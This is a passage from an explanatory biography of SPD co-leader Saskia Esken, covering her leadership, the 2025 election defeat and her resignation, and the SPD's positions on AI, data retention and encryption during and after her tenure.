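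Walter-Borjans did not stand again in December 2021, and Lars Klingbeil, the general secretary who had organised the election campaign, took his place. Klingbeil belonged to the party's more conservative wing, but he and Esken had been allies on digital policy. Delegates elected him with 86.3% of the vote and re-elected her with 76.7%. Two years later they gave her 82.6%, her best result, and him 85.6%. Her position in the party was therefore stronger than when she had started.

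### The 2025 defeat and her departure

In public, Esken was blunt, and her remarks often made the news. In August 2020 she called people demonstrating against pandemic restrictions "Covidiots", and hundreds of them or their sympathisers filed criminal complaints. In an Austrian television interview in May 2024, she called the AfD a Nazi party and compared it to Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda minister.

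Criticism from her own side grew that September, after the SPD had done badly in two eastern state elections. After a deadly knife attack in Solingen, Esken had said on a talk show that not much could be learned from it because the suspect had not been known to the police. Katrin Lange, a minister in the eastern state of Brandenburg, which was about to vote, wanted her to stay off talk shows. Esken's point about the police was narrower than it sounded, but it was a poor answer to voters asking what the government would do.

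Scholz's coalition collapsed in November 2024. Social Democrats then argued publicly for two weeks about whether Boris Pistorius, the popular defence minister, should replace Scholz as candidate for chancellor. Esken and Klingbeil continued to support Scholz. In the February 2025 election, the SPD's vote share fell to 16.4%, more than nine points below its 2021 result. Esken had planned to leave parliament at this election but changed her mind the previous summer.

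Her 12.89% of the vote in Calw, an easy figure for critics to quote, was weaker evidence against her than it looked. Her share there had fallen by about a quarter since 2021, while the SPD's national share had fallen by more than a third. Comparing votes for a person with votes for a party is rough, but it gives no reason to think she did unusually badly in a conservative region.

By March, Social Democrats were openly calling on her to resign. They argued that someone had to take responsibility for such a defeat, and that a leader who put voters off on television could not rebuild the party. Some also feared that a more left-wing course would lose the SPD further support, particularly in the east. That spring, the press reported that she wanted a ministry in the new coalition with the conservatives, which her critics saw as a refusal to accept any consequences.

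Her defenders answered that she had not lost the election alone. Scholz had been the candidate, and Klingbeil had led the party with her for more than three years. Yet Klingbeil took over the parliamentary group within days of the election and then negotiated the coalition, while colleagues publicly discussed how to get rid of Esken. Some saw a woman being blamed for a defeat she shared with two men. Her defenders also credited her with holding together a party that had gone through one leader after another before 2019.

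This defence is fairly strong on blame. It is less convincing as an argument for keeping her, because a party can reasonably want a leader who is better at persuading the public, whoever caused the last defeat. But by that standard, the party should also have asked more of Klingbeil than it did at the time.

On 5 May 2025 the SPD named its ministers, with Klingbeil as vice-chancellor and finance minister and no post for Esken. Six days later she announced on the public broadcaster ARD that she would not stand again as leader. She said it had been an honour to lead the party for almost six years and that she was making room for a fresh start. She did not say she had given in to pressure, but after months of public criticism and her exclusion from the cabinet, it is hard to believe that she had much choice or would have won again.

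Bärbel Bas, the new labour minister and a former president of the Bundestag, succeeded her at the party conference on 27 June with 95% of the votes. Klingbeil kept his post with only 64.9%, so many delegates evidently agreed with Esken's defenders that he shared the responsibility.

Bas stepped down in October 2026. According to Deutschlandfunk's *Nach Bas' Rückzug* (2026), Klingbeil then announced that a conference would hold new elections for the whole leadership. He remains party leader until the conference meets in Bremen in January 2027. taz's *Rennen um SPD-Vorsitz* (2026) reported in mid-November that Hubertus Heil, a former labour minister, was the first to declare his candidacy.

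## What did the SPD say about AI and data under her, and what has she done since?

As party leader, Esken answered with Klingbeil for the SPD's position on everything and no longer steered individual digital bills through the Bundestag. In May 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the party issued its fullest statement on digital policy. *Sozialdemokratische Digitalpolitik* (2023) is a 28-page update of a digital programme from 2015.

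The paper has no named authors, and it is unclear how much of it Esken wrote or shaped. Some passages, notably those on biased data and digital education, resemble her earlier work. But other Social Democrats had been working on the same subjects for years, so the resemblance is weak evidence of her involvement. As co-leader she shared political responsibility for the paper, but its positions are the party's, and she may not have agreed with all of them.

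### AI in the 2023 paper

The party expected AI to help with administration, medicine and teaching, but thought it could just as well lead to discrimination and weaken solidarity. It wanted risk-based regulation, with stricter rules for uses that can do more harm. It called transparency and non-discrimination the highest rules for developing and using AI models. It would give companies and researchers room to experiment, provided this did not weaken existing protections such as labour law.

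The SPD's most specific demand, which has the English name "Human in Command", was that a human should have the last word where necessary, especially in decisions that affect someone's life chances and personal development. The party added that this person must be competent and able to decide independently.

That addition matters if, for example, a job centre uses software to predict which unemployed people will benefit from a training course. A clerk who has three minutes per case and cannot see how the software reached its prediction will usually follow it. The clerk has then formally made the decision, like the bank employee in Esken's 2018 example who always followed the credit score. To decide competently, the clerk would need to understand the prediction, have time to check it and be free to depart from it. The party promised to create the legal and technical conditions for this, but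 did not say what they were or who would determine where a human decision is necessary.

The SPD also wanted democratically controlled language models that serve the public. It proposed supporting specialised models for fields such as health, education and the environment, and building the necessary infrastructure on a European scale. It mainly worried that people and governments would come to depend on a few global companies for AI, as they already did for social networks and other platforms. It did not explain who would own a public model, what it would cost or how citizens would control it.

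In the chapter on education, the party compared the effect of open access to knowledge, and the effect language models like ChatGPT would soon have, with that of the printing press. It wanted computer science to be compulsory in every type of school. It also wanted teachers to learn how to use generative AI sensibly in their lessons and to teach pupils to use it critically. These proposals were close to what Esken had worked on before 2019, and they met the same obstacle, which was that the states run the schools.

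The party worried about control by powerful companies, or by states and other groups that misuse the technology, but did not discuss whether a very capable AI system might escape human control. In the introduction it mentioned a growing sense of losing control, which the "vermeintliche Übermacht" (supposed superior power) of AI applications had recently strengthened. It responded that it was convinced politics can shape digital change. Elsewhere it wrote of "so-called" artificial intelligence and of an artificially created mystery around ChatGPT.

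The subject was already fairly well known by then. In March 2023, thousands of people, including the prominent AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, had signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, partly because of this risk. The omission also leaves a gap in "Human in Command", which assumes that people can still overrule the system.

### Data and encryption in the 2023 paper

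The SPD argued that a few companies control most data and keep it from others, although data becomes more valuable to society when more people can use it. The party therefore wanted more data sharing and suggested organising it through data trusts and data cooperatives. A data trust manages data on behalf of the people or organisations that supply it and decides who may use it and for what. In a data cooperative, the members make those decisions together.

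The SPD went further for large or monopoly-like data collections, whether the state, a company or a platform holds them. It wanted to make sharing them possible for the common good and compulsory where there is a public interest. For example, a city planning its bus routes might demand movement data from a large map service. The party did not say how large a collection would have to be, who would judge the public interest or whether the company would be compensated.

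Wide use of data is hard to combine with strong protection, and health data are an example. The party wanted everyone to have an electronic patient record and to decide who sees what in it. It also wanted a central office to give researchers access to data from different sources. Companies doing research were to have access to anonymised data, but health data were not to become a commodity. Much of this became law within a year. The government of the SPD, Greens and FDP set up such an office and introduced a record for everyone with public health insurance who does not object. It also allowed insurers to analyse the data of members who do not object, to warn them of possible illnesses. This gives insurers a new use for health data, but it is not the discount scheme Esken had criticised in 2018, since contributions still depend on income.

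The paper is firmest on security. The SPD promised a right to encryption and rejected any state attempt to break or bypass it. It also opposed letting authorities keep software flaws secret for their own use, because criminals and authoritarian states can exploit them too. It rejected storing data or monitoring digital communication without suspicion, and instead proposed giving the police more staff and better equipment.

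In May 2023 these promises committed the party to little that was new, because its 2021 coalition agreement already included a right to encryption and allowed communications data to be stored only for a specific reason and with a judge's order. The digital ministry drafted a law on encryption in early 2024, but the coalition collapsed before parliament passed it.

### The negotiations over the AI Act

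The SPD's specialists applied similar ideas to the EU's AI Act while it was being negotiated. When the European Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, Parsa Marvi, one of the SPD Bundestag group's two rapporteurs on the subject, praised it for setting binding rules on generative AI, not just voluntary commitments and codes. In the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *KI-Verordnung* (2023), his colleague Armand Zorn warned that letting companies certify their own high-risk systems would leave a large gap. He also wanted a national register of the AI that public authorities use. The final Act largely left the gap Zorn described, since developers still assess most high-risk systems themselves.

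By November, the SPD-led government was asking for weaker rules on general models than the ones Marvi had praised. In the Bundestag's digital committee on 15 November, Reinhard Brandl of the CSU asked about press reports that Germany was joining France in resisting stricter regulation of foundation models, the large general models behind products like ChatGPT. Anna Christmann, who represented the economics ministry, replied that the government wanted the stricter parts of the Act to apply to particular uses of a model, while its developers would mainly have to meet transparency rules. A few days later, Germany, France and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models regulate themselves through codes of conduct.

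The argument for this approach was that Europe had few such models and strict rules might prevent it from building more. Brandl told the committee that 73% of them were in the United States and 15% came from China. The argument has some force, but it fits poorly with the SPD's demand for democratic control. The EU eventually agreed on binding duties for all general models and stricter ones for the most powerful. The Act's preamble also mentions problems in keeping such models under human control, which the SPD's paper does not discuss.

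At the same meeting, the committee discussed the AI Safety Summit held two weeks earlier at Bletchley Park in England, where the British government had wanted countries to discuss the gravest risks from the most advanced AI. Marvi asked how the German government saw cooperation with China and how it would secure the influence of civil society. He also asked about the criticism that the summit's declaration dealt mainly with risks far in the future and too little with present ones. Christmann thought it right to look at the most advanced systems, since she expected further developments there, but said the government also had to watch the effects of current models closely.

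Esken had little formal part in this work. The Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung* (2023), an extract from the minutes of the committee's 49th meeting, lists her as a substitute member, while Marvi put the SPD's questions. This division of labour was normal for a party leader, but it makes her own views on AI in these years hard to establish from the party's documents. She still appeared in public on digital subjects. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a foundation close to the SPD, invited her as party leader to discuss living well in the digital world with the journalist Sara Weber. The invitation calls for democratic, publicly run platforms, as the 2023 paper does, but the foundation wrote the invitation, not Esken.

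None of these documents shows what Esken thinks about extreme risks from AI. Her 2018 essay was about discrimination, secrecy and solidarity, and the party's later neglect of advanced AI is not evidence that she herself dismissed the danger.

### Data retention returns

At a retreat in early September 2024, the SPD's members of the Bundestag called for data retention, which the party had rejected sixteen months earlier, and for biometric surveillance. Both demands contradicted the coalition agreement. The retreat took place about a week after the government had responded to the Solingen knife attack with new security measures.

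The government's own plans would have let the police search the internet for faces matching a suspect's photograph, and let the migration office identify asylum seekers the same way. Critics doubted that this was compatible with the AI Act, which bans indiscriminately collecting facial images from the internet to build a recognition database. In June 2023, Marvi had welcomed the European Parliament's position as a signal against surveillance, and Zorn had insisted that nobody weaken its bans.

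A German party and its parliamentary group can diverge like this because they are separate organisations. The party's conference and executive decide its programme. The group elects its own leaders and votes on its own positions, and under the constitution its members are not bound by anyone's instructions, including their party's. They also have to respond to events and work with ministers. Nancy Faeser, the SPD interior minister, had long wanted providers to store IP addresses, and after Solingen the party was under pressure to show it was acting on security.

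The law had also changed. In its 2022 judgment against the German rules, the EU Court of Justice allowed some storage of IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, and it allowed more in April 2024. If the police find an IP address in the records of a website that distributes images of child abuse, they can ask the internet provider which customer was using it, but providers often delete this information within days. Storing IP addresses reveals less than storing the call and location records that the 2015 law covered. Someone who voted against that law could therefore support the narrower version and still hold at least some of their original objections.

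This explains only part of the reversal. The SPD wrote its 2023 paper after the first of these judgments and still rejected storing data without suspicion, with no exception for IP addresses. The argument about IP addresses also doesn't justify searching the internet for faces.

Esken attended the retreat, but there is no roll call for the decision like the one from 2015, and it is unclear whether she supported it. In April 2025 the SPD and the conservatives agreed in their coalition negotiations to make providers store IP addresses for three months, which the FDP attacked in *Die Bürgerrechte bleiben auf der Strecke* (2025). The agreement also provided for AI-assisted searches that compare faces with publicly available images online. Esken helped negotiate the agreement as party leader and signed it that May.

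As leader, Esken signed up to a policy that her party's own paper had ruled out. She may have accepted it to secure a coalition, so her signature does not show that she had changed her mind since voting against data retention in 2015. But the conservatives were not solely responsible, because the SPD group had asked for much the same thing eight months earlier.

Some in the party still oppose data retention. In May 2026, a state conference of the Berlin SPD adopted the motion *Keine anlasslosen Datenspeicherungen*, which called on SPD ministers and members of parliament to reject the storage of connection and location data without suspicion. It also called for deleting the duty to store traffic data, including IP addresses, from the telecommunications law. Such a motion puts pressure on members of parliament, but they can still vote against it.

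### The party looks for an AI policy again

Three years after the 2023 paper, some members seemed to think the SPD lacked a proper policy on AI. In SPD Hamburg's *Künstliche Intelligenz strategisch sozialdemokratisch besetzen* (2026), a motion for the state party conference, the local branch Eimsbüttel-Süd asked the federal party to develop an overall plan that would combine competitiveness with secure jobs, retraining and a fair share for employees in the gains from higher productivity. The branch argued that whether AI leads to mass unemployment or better work is a political decision, and warned that the SPD would lose influence over economic and social policy if it left the subject to others.

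The motion does not mention the 2023 paper, which already contained several of these ideas. The party had promised a "digital dividend" from higher productivity, perhaps as a four-day week, and a stronger say for employees when companies introduce AI. Perhaps the branch did not know the paper or found it too general. AI has also developed quickly since then, which would justify a new attempt. It is unclear whether the Hamburg conference passed the motion on to the federal party.

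The branch wanted the concept to become part of the SPD's new basic programme, which is to replace the one from 2007 and last for about a decade. The party was still working on the programme in September 2026, when a group called the Erhard-Eppler-Kreis published its own proposals for an AI section in Blog der Republik's *Zehn Thesen zur Künstlichen Intelligenz für das neue sozialdemokratische Grundsatzprogramm* (2026). The party has not adopted these theses. In the same month, according to the Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Debatte im Bundestag* (2026), speakers from several parliamentary groups in the Bundestag thanked the Greens for requesting a debate on AI regulation.

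### Chairing the education and family committee

Esken's main job in parliament since 2025 has been chairing the committee for education, family, senior citizens, women and youth. The Bundestag's *Einsetzung von Ausschüssen*, the motion that set up the committees in May 2025, gave it 38 members. She had taken the chair by June, while still party leader, and signed the agenda in the Bundestag's *Tagesordnung* (2025). She was still chair a year later, according to the Bundestag's *Tagesordnung 25. Sitzung* (2026).

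The post brings her back to the subjects of her first application in 2008. A chair prepares the agenda, runs the meetings and represents the committee, but has only one vote and cannot impose a policy on the other members. Other committees deal with digital policy and research, so general AI regulation is mostly outside her remit. Her committee deals with AI when it affects schools, training or young people.

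The committee also has a small commission for children's interests. The Bundestag's *Kurzprotokoll der 1. Sitzung* (2025) lists both Esken and Michael Hose of the CDU as chairing the commission's first meeting that July. She probably opened it as head of the main committee and then handed over to him, so the entry probably doesn't mean she holds a second permanent post.

In June 2026, a government-appointed commission of experts presented proposals on children's use of social media. Köver (2026), in *Expert\*innen-Kommission schlägt Alternativen zum Social-Media-Verbot vor*, reports that they included an EU-wide ban on social media for children under 13 and more duties for platforms. The SPD's own newspaper, vorwärts, covered the proposals the same day in *Social Media und Jugendschutz* (2026). In 2023 the party had relied on media literacy and stronger rules for platforms, without proposing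 an age limit. The decision is now up to politicians, but the Bundestag could not introduce an EU-wide ban alone.

The committee scheduled a public discussion for 7 October 2026 with experts on AI in vocational training and careers advice, announced in the Bundestag's *Öffentliches Fachgespräch zum Thema „Was soll ich werden, ChatGPT?“* (2026) ("What should I become, ChatGPT?"). It was to last an hour, followed by a closed session. As chair, Esken would normally have run the discussion, though that alone would not reveal her own position. The subject was a sensible one for a federal committee. The states control vocational schools too, but federal law governs the part of an apprenticeship that takes place in a company, so the Bundestag can change what apprentices learn there about AI.
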